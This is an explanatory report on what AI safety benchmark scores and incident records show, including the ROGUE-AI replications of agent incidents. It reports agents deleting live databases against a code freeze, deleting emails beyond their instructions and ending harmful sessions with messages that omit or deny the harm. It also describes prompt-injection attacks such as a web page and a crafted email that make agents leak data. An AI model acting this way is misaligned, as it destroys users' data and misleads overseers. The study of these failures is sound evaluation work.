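# What AI safety benchmark scores do and do not show: reporting coverage limits, uncertain severity labels and rare failure mechanisms

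## What does a safety benchmark score measure, and what is it mistaken for?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure how often an AI system behaves harmfully. Most AI benchmarks are for comparing models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and performance metrics that a community of researchers shares for this purpose.

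Safety scores are now used for more than comparing systems. Developers publish them when they release a model, and customers consult them when they choose one. Regulators also rely on them. Eriksson and colleagues list the provisions of the EU AI Act that depend on benchmarks, including the one for classifying general-purpose models with systemic risk. They also reviewed about 100 critical studies and warn against disproportionate trust in such tests. Comparing two systems requires little more than that both took the same test, but a decision to release, buy or permit a system also requires the result to hold outside the test.

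Some recent benchmarks take their cases from incidents, meaning documented events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. These incident-grounded benchmarks are realistic in that every case resembles something that happened. But they are limited to failures that happened, that someone reported and that someone else could reconstruct.

### An invented benchmark

Office-100, an invented benchmark for agents that do clerical work, illustrates most of the terms. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a shell, a browser or email. Its scaffold is the tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). The same model can behave quite differently in a different scaffold, so a benchmark always tests the model and scaffold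 together.

Office-100 has 100 cases. Each case consists of a task, an environment and a rule that decides whether harm occurred. The environment is everything around the agent when it acts: its tools, data and permissions, and the people it deals with. In Office-100 that is a mock company with a mailbox, a shared drive, a live database, a test copy of that database and a few scripted colleagues. The tester runs the agent once on each case. In 97 runs the rule finds no harm, and in three it does:

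- In case 17 the agent has to clear out old records from the test database, and deletes them from the live one.
- In case 58 it reads a supplier's web page, obeys instructions that someone hid in the text, and emails the company's price list to a stranger.
- In case 83 it sends a salary spreadsheet to a colleague who shares a first name with the intended recipient.

Each harm had its own mechanism (the causal path from the agent's action to the damage). The harm rate, the share of test runs in which harm occurred, was 3%.

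That 3% depends jointly on the model, how the tester provokes it, the scoring rule, the kind of threat considered and the choice of cases, according to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same, so it is a mistake to read the rate as a property of the model alone. A benchmark based on real incidents shows how much the rate can change. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a framework that rebuilds a reported agent incident offline and pairs it with a control that removes only the cause blamed for the incident. Agents built on five models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, but rarely did any harm when that cause was removed.

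### Four claims from one score

Someone who reads "3%" on Office-100 may come away with any of four beliefs, each stronger than the one before:

1. The agent did harm in 3 of these 100 runs.
2. It would do harm at about this rate on similar cases.
3. It will do harm at about this rate in use.
4. It is safe.

The first claim records what happened, and it depends only on the scoring rule having caught any harm that occurred. The rule can miss harm because many agent benchmarks check the final result and ignore the steps that led to it. Kirgis and colleagues collect examples from agents' logs, including agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. They also point out that a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code. If the Office-100 rule checks only the finished task, an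 agent that copied the payroll file to a public folder along the way would count among the 97 passes.

The second claim requires enough cases, fairly sampled from some larger family. Three harms in 100 independent runs give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 8.5%, which is more than a tenfold range. If the 100 cases are ten situations worded ten ways each, the effective sample size is closer to ten and the interval is wider. Kaur adds that the agent's good conduct must extend beyond the exact wording of the tests, so that a pass reflects a real disposition and not practice at passing. This is one reason Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "observed frequency" to "probability" in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 such benchmarks.

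The third claim assumes that the system will have the same tools, permissions and safeguards in use as it had in the test, behave the same way when nobody is testing it, and meet the same mix of situations. The last assumption is about exposure, which is how often a system meets a given kind of situation in use. Suppose ten of the Office-100 cases, including case 58, send the agent to outside web pages. The harm rate is then 1 in 10 on browsing cases and 2 in 90 on the rest. If those rates held despite the tiny samples, a firm whose agent browses in half of its tasks should expect harm in about 6% of all its tasks, and a firm using the same agent without browsing should expect harm in about 2%.

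Misreading a benchmark score can lead someone to overestimate risk as well as underestimate it. ROGUE-AI's figures of 18% to 33% come from situations that all contain the hazard, because each one recreates an incident. Anyone who took these figures for the rate at which agents do harm in ordinary work would greatly overestimate that rate.

The fourth claim has no rate in it. To get from 3% to "safe", a reader has to judge that the remaining harm is tolerable and that nothing beyond the tested range matters much. Whether the harm is tolerable depends on how severe it is and who bears it, which more test runs cannot settle. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day with a 3% harm rate does harm 300 times a day. A firm might put up with that if the harms are misfiled documents, but could not survive it if they are emptied databases. Yet people go straight from the first claim to the fourth. Kirgis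 and colleagues write that when an agent scores well, deployers "naturally assume it is ready for real-world deployment".

Some publishers stay close to the first claim. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results, states that claim exactly when it describes its score for reward hacking (cheating to complete a task) as the "share of runs in which the agent cheated, mean of 25 scenarios". The line just before that description, "How often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks", is closer to the third claim.

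### What one failure proves and what a pass does not

Case 17 shows that this agent can delete live records by mistake in an environment like this one, and no number of later passes will make that false. But the 97 passes are evidence about the situations in which they occurred, and about other situations only to the extent that they are similar.

A failure has to be genuine to show that a system is capable of a harm. A faulty scoring rule or a broken mock tool can make a test record a harm that never happened, so testers try to reproduce a failure before relying on it. Kaur calculates that if a test procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable of the harm by 1/ε, or by 20 when ε is 5%. If the harm is rare, a clean result barely changes those odds, because a system capable of it would probably have passed too.

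It would be easy to conclude that passes are worthless, and Kaur's main point is that they are not. Much depends on whether the question is if a harm can happen or how often it does. Suppose an evaluator is torn between two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is only half of p. A clean result over n independent cases is likelier under the lower rate. It multiplies the odds on the higher rate by

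((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has n = 520. If the harm rate p is 1%, finding no harms in 520 runs multiplies the odds on the worse hypothesis by about 0.07, which is substantial evidence against it. If p is 0.1%, the multiplier is 0.77, and the evaluator learns little. A single harm would then multiply the odds by 1.54, a somewhat bigger shift. The two results are equally strong evidence when p is about 0.13%, and the single harm is stronger only below that rate.

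At p = 1%, even one harm in 520 runs favours the safer hypothesis, because we would expect about five harms under the worse hypothesis and between two and three under the safer one. A single failure therefore proves that the harm is possible, but it can still be evidence that the harm is less frequent.

By the same formula, a perfect score on Office-100 would have provided little evidence for distinguishing between low harm rates. With no harm in 100 cases, the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate fall to 0.60 times their previous value, and the odds of 0.1% against 0.05% fall to 0.95 times theirs. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that p is the harm rate on cases of this kind. It does not apply to environments that the cases leave out.

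### Three sources of overgeneralisation

Overgeneralising from a score means drawing conclusions about situations that the cases do not represent. Readers can do this with Office-100 in three ways.

The plainest limit is missing coverage. Coverage is the share of a stated range of environments and mechanisms that the cases test. Office-100 has no case with a payment system and none in which two agents edit the same file. Office-100 could list these gaps when it is published, and adding more cases could close them.

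Adding more cases would not make uncertain labels more certain. In case 83, the salary file went to the wrong person, but that person works for the company. One annotator calls it a slip and another calls it a data breach. Graders record these judgments as severity labels, which rate how bad an outcome is. Many benchmarks now leave the grading to a judge model, a language model that labels the conduct of the system under test. If the label on case 83 changes from harm to no harm, the harm rate drops from 3% to 2%, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

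A benchmark also leaves out failure mechanisms that nobody has seen yet. One written before anyone thought of hiding instructions in web pages would not have included case 58, and nobody could have listed the gap, because nobody knew about it. Incident records help only a little, because each rare mechanism appears in them once or not at all.

### Scores presented as safety

In June 2025, Microsoft added safety rankings to Azure AI Foundry, its platform for choosing and running models. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) announced "a dedicated safety leaderboard highlighting the safest models" and recommended it especially for high-risk fields such as healthcare. The ranking is based on HarmBench, a public set of prompts that ask for harmful content in seven categories, including cybercrime and harassment. Microsoft explains in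 its documentation that it sends these prompts without attack strategies and with the platform's safety filters turned off.

The leaderboard measures how often a model without added filters complies with an undisguised request for something harmful. A hospital would presumably keep the filters on, which makes its system safer than the score suggests, but it might face disguised requests, which make it less safe. The hospital also has to worry about wrong doses in answers to honest questions, which HarmBench does not test for. Liu cautions that no single open-source benchmark can represent "the full spectrum of model safety", but this caveat appears some way below the word "safest", and a customer who sorts the models by score sees only the ranking.

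News coverage simplifies the results further. In *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet*, Lazzaro (2025) reported for Fortune on an audit by the testing firm Holistic AI and wrote that "Anthropic may have the safest model". The auditors had tried 37 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to make a model drop its rules, and 200 other prompts on sensitive topics and known challenges. Claude passed every test. OpenAI's o1 also resisted all 37 jailbreaks but gave unsafe answers to 2% of the other prompts (four answers). If two equally safe models had given four unsafe answers between them at random, all four would have come from the same model about one time in eight. The result is therefore weak evidence that Claude is the safest model, though Lazzaro hedges with "may" and warns in the same article that security does not equal safety.

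Asiae's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* was based on an even smaller margin. In August 2026, the Korean company Kakao announced that one of its small models had scored 0.70, against 0.68 for a Google model of similar size. A judge model graded the responses on a Korean-language benchmark that Kakao had helped develop.

Amazon's case is harder to fault because it rests on much more than benchmarks. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that external reviewers agree the model is "safe for public release". The evidence included expert attempts to provoke the model and an independent study with nearly 800 participants. That study found that the model gave meaningful help with planning radiological attacks, and Amazon added filters and monitoring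 in response.

All of this work concerned three domains: weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and automated AI research. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) had used the same phrase about an earlier model after tests in the same domains, but specified that the model was safe "as per our commitments" at the Paris AI summit. In this sense, "safe" means below Amazon's thresholds in those domains, and the evidence supports that claim reasonably well. But the 2026 report also describes its results as "indicative" for the model behind Nova Act, Amazon's product for agents that work in a web browser. None of the three domains covers an agent that orders the wrong goods or pastes a password into the wrong form.

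The Safety Index, introduced in December 2026, is the most recent example of a broad name given to a narrower test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces it by recalling recent incidents in which models caused harm while persistently pursuing their goals. The index, which the company calls a first step, measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. All three tasks that went wrong in Office-100 were harmless requests, which the index counts as correct to accept.

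## Which failures reach a public incident record?

An incident-grounded benchmark can contain only failures that somebody recorded. If the Office-100 agent worked in a few thousand real companies and kept making its three mistakes, some of the emptied databases would end up in the news. Most of the misdirected salary spreadsheets would not, because the colleague who received one would delete it, or read it and keep quiet. Anyone who later built tests from the news would find plenty of database deletions and hardly any misdirected files, regardless of which mistake was more common.

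### How the main records are made

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that there was still no consensus definition of an AI incident by July 2025. The paper counts both harms and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) as incidents.

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that it was modelled partly on the CVE programme, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and aims to make repeat incidents less likely. Contributors send in news reports and other documents, and volunteer editors group the ones that describe the same event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which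 an AI system is implicated. The harm is described as alleged because the editors record what sources claim and do not rule on every claim.

People also review the entries in AIAAIC, a repository of "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies". It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, a definition quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025). Because the repository also includes controversies, an entry does not need a proven harm.

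The OECD selects events for its incident record mostly with software. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service groups articles into events and how language models then sort the AI-related ones. An event is classified as an incident if AI led to actual harm and as a hazard if it plausibly could have. Other events are left out.

The newest collection focuses on agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source for *The Agent Incident Registry*, including court records, security advisories and other incident databases. The registry includes vulnerabilities and research demonstrations that never hurt anyone, most of which the AI Incident Database would exclude.

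The sizes of the first two collections below come from a snapshot taken for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

| Record | What gets in | Who decides | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms | Volunteer editors | 1,505 incidents (17 June 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Public incidents and controversies | Human reviewers | 2,249 entries (17 June 2026) |
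| OECD monitor | Harms and plausible hazards in the news | Language models | About 10 or about 30 new entries a day (the OECD gives both figures) |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent-related harms, attacks, vulnerabilities and demonstrations | One curator, then a second reviewer | 487 records (5 September 2026) |

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) counted 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025, so the total rose by 73% in 17 months. More harm could explain the rise, but so could more users, more journalists covering the subject or more volunteers.

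### From the event to the entry

A failure enters a public incident record only if somebody notices it, traces it to an AI system and makes it public, and the record's maintainers then find and accept it. Failures drop out at every step, some kinds far more often than others.

People quickly notice an empty production database, but they may never notice one wrong figure in a long spreadsheet, and they cannot rely on the agent's own account of its work. In the test runs of *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, agents built on Gemini 3.5 Flash ended 77 of their 136 harmful sessions with a message that omitted or denied the harm, and agents built on GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. Li and colleagues also point out that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, so damage that builds up over months or years, such as a loss of critical thinking, is unlikely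 to appear in them.

AI failures can be mistaken for human ones. Li and colleagues note that some people hide their use of AI at work or at university. Any resulting error then looks like an ordinary human one. Agents also act through their users' accounts. Coding agents have pushed internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' names, and an outsider who found one might well blame the employee.

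Some reports make the opposite mistake and blame an AI system for something people did. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and found human error. This was one of 253 reported incidents that the ROGUE-AI pipeline compared with the most detailed source it could open. The pipeline confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. False blame therefore looks rare among reported incidents, at least where a better source exists. The comparison cannot identify cases where a person took the blame for harm an agent caused.

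Someone also has to tell the public about the failure. Li and colleagues observe that nobody requires or rewards companies for publishing the problems they find while designing and testing a product. Sensational cases that the public easily understands, such as deepfake impersonations, probably get more than their share of reports. Kumar and colleagues write that people seldom report a safeguard that worked, and for 390 of their 487 records the sources do not show how any safeguard performed.

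Public records miss incidents that their compilers' searches don't reach. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, and for some events elsewhere they relied on English summaries from the AI Incident Database. They did not record each event's language or country, so nobody can work out from the registry how much this left out. The OECD's method tends to overcount stories that stay in the news, because it attaches articles to an event for four days and later articles are likely to enter as a separate event.

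Wang and colleagues found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, but only six appeared in both. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from a similar overlap, by catching animals twice and counting how many were caught both times. The same calculation gives 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 such incidents, of which the two collections hold 30 between them. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes the two collections are independent, while both draw on the press and are likely to pick up the same prominent stories. The overlap also cannot reveal incidents that nobody published, so Kumar and colleagues refuse to estimate completeness from the duplicates among their own sources.

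Researchers can also miss relevant incidents when they search a collection. Wang and colleagues searched for agent incidents by product name, tag and title, then read a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 entries their search had not selected. Twenty-three of the 280, about 8%, belonged in the study. If the same proportion held across all 2,775 entries, the search missed nearly 230 incidents, compared with the 695 they analysed.

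Finally, a reported failure must meet the database's rules for inclusion. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of submissions to the AI Incident Database that did not qualify because the definition of an incident requires an event. By default, the current rules also exclude failures that stay inside testing, false citations caught in a private draft, proof-of-concept attacks that harm nobody, and ordinary service outages.

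Near misses enter the record only under a narrow rule. Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. Under this rule, if the Office-100 agent's own confirmation prompt had stopped it from deleting the live records, the event would not have been included. The rule is sensible for a collection of harms, but it means the collection can't be used to measure how often built-in safeguards work. In an early batch of 100 incidents that the AI Incident Database sorted by outcome, 41 were harms, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear.

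### What the Agent Incident Registry's percentages measure

Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each has a source they could open and a verbatim quotation from it. They left another 52 leads out of every statistic because those leads lacked such a source.

The registry's most useful distinction is between realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, and a capability that someone only demonstrated. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, which counts as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on it. Although that attack is called a "real-world exploit" in the paper about it, nobody documented harm to a customer, so the registry lists it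 as demonstrated.

In 336 of the records a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those, or 24%, involve realised harm. Most of the others describe no failure in ordinary use. Of the 336 records, 242 are vulnerabilities that someone disclosed or demonstrations that researchers staged, and only three of these involve realised harm. The 24% is therefore not the share of agent failures that hurt someone, or the chance that an agent does harm. If researchers had published half as many vulnerabilities and demonstrations, the share would have been about 37% without any change in how agents behaved.

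Ten websites supply just over half of the 336 records. Realised harm appears in 24% of all records, but in 40% (67 of 166) when those ten sites are excluded. A single security research site, Embrace The Red, accounts for 75 records, none of them with realised harm. One prolific blogger can therefore lower the share of records with realised harm, and make agents look less harmful by this measure, by finding more vulnerabilities.

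The share of records that involve realised harm also depends on how the records are labelled. In a wider subset of 380 records, which adds autonomous machines that use no generative AI, 33% involve realised harm. In some records, it is debatable whether the agent itself acted, was the target of an attack, or produced output that a person acted on. The share ranges from 27% to 42% depending on how one assigns the debatable records.

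The registry's records are also not enough to determine whether greater autonomy causes more harm. The share of records with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But the groups contain different mixes of record types. Disclosures or demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 assistant records, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full registry the same mix of record types, the shares became 42%, 34% and 45%, and no longer rose steadily with autonomy.

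A harm rate needs a denominator, the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred. For any one kind of failure,

records = exposure × harm rate × share of harms that reach the record

and a registry supplies only the left-hand side. Suppose agents send a million emails and clean up 10,000 databases, and each kind of task goes wrong once in a thousand times. That makes 1,000 misdirected emails and ten wrongly deleted databases. If one misdirected email in 500 becomes public, and every second deletion does, the registry will hold two emails and five deletions. The tasks are equally risky and the emails did harm a hundred times as often, yet deletions lead the table. Records also hide differences in scale, since a malware campaign with thousands of victims counts as one record, just like a single lost file.

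Kumar and colleagues state that no count in the registry estimates incidence or the risk of any vendor's product. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which gives it an interest in what they collect and how they label it. The planned process for corrections independent of the employer was not yet running when they froze the data. The employer might gain from alarming figures, so it counts in the paper's favour that they warn readers against relying on the most alarming ones. But they still chose what to search for, and the second reviewer could see the curator's labels, so that check was not independent.

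### Attacks in demonstrations and harm in the wild

Security researchers mostly show what an attacker could make an agent do, but much of the harm that reaches the news involves no attacker. The ROGUE-AI catalogue of November 2026 contains 199 eligible incidents, all first reported since January 2025. Of these, 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on products already on the market, and 88 of the 89 involve an adversary. Another 72 caused harm in the wild, and 62 of the 72 had no adversary.

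The demonstrations and the recorded harms also have few causes in common. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only two of the 72 harms. The most common harm was data loss, in 32 of the 72 incidents, and the most common cause was acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong file path, database or recipient. One assistant, told only to suggest which emails to delete, lost that instruction when it shortened its working context, then deleted more than 200 emails. The public mostly hears about failures like case 17 in Office-100, rather than the kind researchers demonstrate, which is closer to case 58.

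Language models assigned these labels, but a few errors would not remove the contrast. Another model relabelled the 72 incidents without access to the original answers, and its labels for whether there was an attacker matched the originals in 66 cases. Even if all six mismatches were incidents wrongly listed as having no attacker, 56 of the 72 would still have none.

The catalogue's rules for including incidents are a bigger concern. It lists ten attack campaigns from threat reports separately, and adding them to the harms in the wild would lower the share without an adversary from 86% to 76%. It also excludes incidents caused by an agent's malicious owner. Kumar and colleagues include misuse and go back to 2022. Of their 81 realised harms by generative agents, 44 came from attacks in the wild and only 34 (42%) from failures with no adversary. Detection also affects the split, because victims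 usually notice a deletion but may never learn of a quiet theft of data.

The exact proportion is unknown, so the catalogue's 62-to-10 split is not a sound basis for dividing a benchmark's cases. But both collections support the conclusion that agents have caused a good deal of harm without an attacker's help, all of which a benchmark made only of attacks leaves out.

Trends in incident records can reflect changes in use and reporting as well as in how agents behave. In the ROGUE-AI catalogue, incidents without an adversary rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with one rose only from 50 to 59. Agents may have become more error-prone, or people may have given them far more work. Journalists may also have started looking for such stories after the first few.

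### What incident records are good for

The same problem arose in aviation decades earlier. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports from people in aviation about things that went wrong. Its staff merge multiple reports of one event into a single incident, much as the AI collections do. NASA warns that the reports cannot show how often such events happen in total or give a stable trend, and Kumar and colleagues cite this as a precedent for their own restraint.

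Aviation does have accident rates, but they come from sources other than incident reports. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. Fatal crashes are hard to hide and airlines know how far they fly, so the counts of deaths and miles are both reasonably reliable. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent would be a count of tasks by type and a duty to report failures in them. Developers could presumably supply the counts from their logs, but the public records don't include them.

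Unlike NASA, Li and colleagues treat incident repositories as a starting point for estimating how often harms occur. They report the "prevalence" of each cause in 499 generative AI incidents, 198 of which involved malicious use, but warn that the sample is probably unrepresentative. Strictly, the 198 shows how often malicious use appears in public reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists insurance among the uses of incident information, but an insurer cannot set a premium from public reports alone, because it also needs to know how many agents ran without trouble. A more modest use of the records is as evidence of what gets attention. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the OECD's data this way, sorting the reports into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of coverage over time.

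Incident records are much stronger evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens, because one well-documented deletion is enough to show that such a failure is possible. Engineers can also learn what to fix from repeated cases with the same cause, even when nobody knows the rate. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports on a project that uses language models to classify and grade entries in the AI Incident Database. The update credits incident reporting with major safety improvements in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power because reporting helped people identify recurring risks.

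Benchmark designers can also use the records to check whether their test cases cover each documented mechanism. Kumar and colleagues did this with InjecAgent, a benchmark whose 1,054 cases all involve an attacker. Their registry holds 92 failures that needed no attacker. This comparison does not require knowing how common a failure is, since one genuine record is enough to show that a benchmark misses a mechanism. But a mechanism that appears in no record may be harmless, or it may be one that nobody has noticed, disclosed or thought to search for.

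## What is lost when an incident is rebuilt as a test?

To turn a recorded incident into a benchmark case, someone has to decide which parts of it matter and build a situation in which another agent could fail the same way. ROGUE-AI does this for 96 agent incidents, and its main example is the Replit deletion of July 2025.

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent about a week building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports the loss of records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked at empty query results and run commands without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad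 Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

Even for an incident this well known, a tester has to choose sources carefully. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but that the rollback worked. The AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) still lists the outcome as "permanent data loss". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* is correct about the rollback and links to five news reports, but it doesn't name the language model behind the agent or include a session log or the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

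### From the report to a test

ROGUE-AI treats an incident report as a claim about cause and effect with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment, an action by the agent and the resulting harm. Language models do most of the conversion from report to test. One checks the report against the most detailed source it can open, and another writes a "claim card" that links each part to a sentence in the report. A third builds the test, and a model from a different vendor reviews it.

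In the Replit test, the agent works on a demo application inside a sealed container. Its system prompt includes a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives is broken. According to a file in the project, the test and live versions of the application share one database. The project's automated tests begin by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its repair deletes 1,206 live records.

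The builder also makes a matched control, a copy of the test that lacks only the hazard. In the Replit control, the automated tests create their tables in a temporary database, so running them is harmless. After each run, a program checks the database for harm and does not use the agent's account of what happened.

Each model runs both versions several times. The effect of the hazard on a model M is the difference between the two harm rates:

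effect on M = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

Because the experimenter decides whether the hazard is present, comparing runs with and without it measures its effect. In the Replit test, the five models together wiped the records in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs, a difference of about 50 percentage points. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna never deleted anything, even in 60 extra runs, while GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one deletion in six runs combined. Most of the deletions must therefore have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

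*Replication of Agentic Security Events* sets five conditions for a valid test:

1. An agent can reach the hazard, so that at least some way of behaving leads to the harm.
2. The harm needs the hazard, so that even a reckless agent does no harm in the control.
3. The two versions differ in nothing except the hazard.
4. An agent doing the task in the ordinary way meets the hazard, with no stronger push towards it than the report describes.
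5. Every element comes from the report or a primary source. The builder fills gaps with neutral defaults, marks them as such and adds nothing else.

Scripted agents, one reckless and one careful, help to check the first two conditions, and comparing files checks the third. These three conditions make the comparison fair. The last two matter because a test can meet the first three and still test something other than the reported incident.

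The checks are good but imperfect. In seven of the replications that reproduced the harm, no control passed the file comparison, so part of the measured effect may come from some other difference. Four builds contained a sentence about scoring or a deadline that was not in the report. Removing it made almost no difference. Agents did harm in 27 of 57 runs without it and 27 of 59 with it.

The harder problem in the Replit case is that the rebuilt version may not reproduce how the data was destroyed. In that version, an agent destroys the data by running tests, perhaps without realising that they are dangerous. The real agent's messages say that it ran database commands against explicit orders, but they are weak evidence because agents often misreport what they did. The Register reported that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test without deleting a database. It is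 therefore plausible that running tests destroyed the data, but none of these reports confirms it. The replication is good evidence that a shared database makes ordinary work dangerous, which is the problem Masad's fix addresses, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent would knowingly break a code freeze.

The test also covers only one of the harms. Lemkin complained of fake data, false test results and the wrong advice about recovery as well. The program that checks for harm looks for missing records, so an agent that kept the records but invented 4,000 customers would pass.

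### How often the harm came back

The researchers built 108 replications of the 96 incidents, with more than one for some incidents. Five current models from four vendors ran each replication three times, and the results fell into four groups.

| Result in the main runs | Meaning | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Significantly more harm with the hazard than without it | 32 |
| Suggestive | Some harm with the hazard, but too little to be significant | 23 |
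| Not reproduced | No harm in any run with the hazard | 51 |
| No control | Harm with the hazard, but no finished control run | 2 |

Each model did harm in 18% to 33% of its runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of its control runs. GPT-5.6-luna, at the low end, did harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard and in 1 of 549 control runs. This is strong evidence that the hazards, not the tasks alone, caused the harm. The results were also stable when GPT-5.6-luna repeated 15 of the replications 30 times each. Every replication that had produced harm did so again, and none of the others did.

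The researchers then went back to the 51 replications that had failed. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of them without any change to the test. Another 16 produced harm after repairs, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the product, and the controls received the same repairs. The remaining 12 never did. Adding the 39 new successes to the 57 replications that had already produced harm gives 96 out of 108, or 89%.

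The 89% is the share of incidents for which the researchers could get some model to do the reported harm at least once. The 18% to 33% figures are the share of runs in which a given current model does harm when it encounters the hazard. If each of 100 replications produced harm in just one of its 15 runs, all 100 would count as reproduced, but the harm rate would be under 7%.

The 89% can only rise as researchers try more models and more repairs, and without those extra attempts it would have been 53%. It is a reasonable measure of how many reports describe something that can happen, but not of how dangerous current models are. The researchers conclude that current models no longer make the mistakes behind the 23 harms that only older or weaker models reproduced. That may be too strong, since 15 runs without harm are still consistent with a harm rate of up to about 20%.

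The harm rate also depends far more on the incident than on the model. Differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explain 2%. All five models did harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. Rebuilding a different set of incidents could therefore produce a very different harm rate for the same models.

### What the reports leave out

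*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs to reconstruct an agent incident, including the exact model version and settings, the system prompt, the user's messages, everything the agent read and did, and the state of its tools before and after. Public databases contain almost none of this. Developers hold much of it but may not keep it for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the company stored nothing.

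ROGUE-AI fills such gaps with defaults. If the system prompt is unknown, it uses one from the product's documentation or a generic one. If the model is unknown, it uses current models. Even a neutrally worded default can change the result. Lemkin had worked with his agent for days and had repeatedly told it not to make changes without permission, whereas a rebuilt session starts fresh and ends after at most 26 turns.

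Missing context seems to explain most of the 12 replications that never worked. Seven involve deleted data or cloud systems, and their reports include the harmful command but little of what led up to it. In the other five, no model took the reported step. One of these is EchoLeak, the crafted email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Ezell and colleagues use the same attack as a case study and conclude that public information is not enough to tell whether Copilot failed to recognise the hidden commands or recognised them and obeyed anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 called the request in ROGUE-AI's rebuilt version an attack and refused it. The model may be safer than Copilot was, or the rebuilt email may be less persuasive than the real one.

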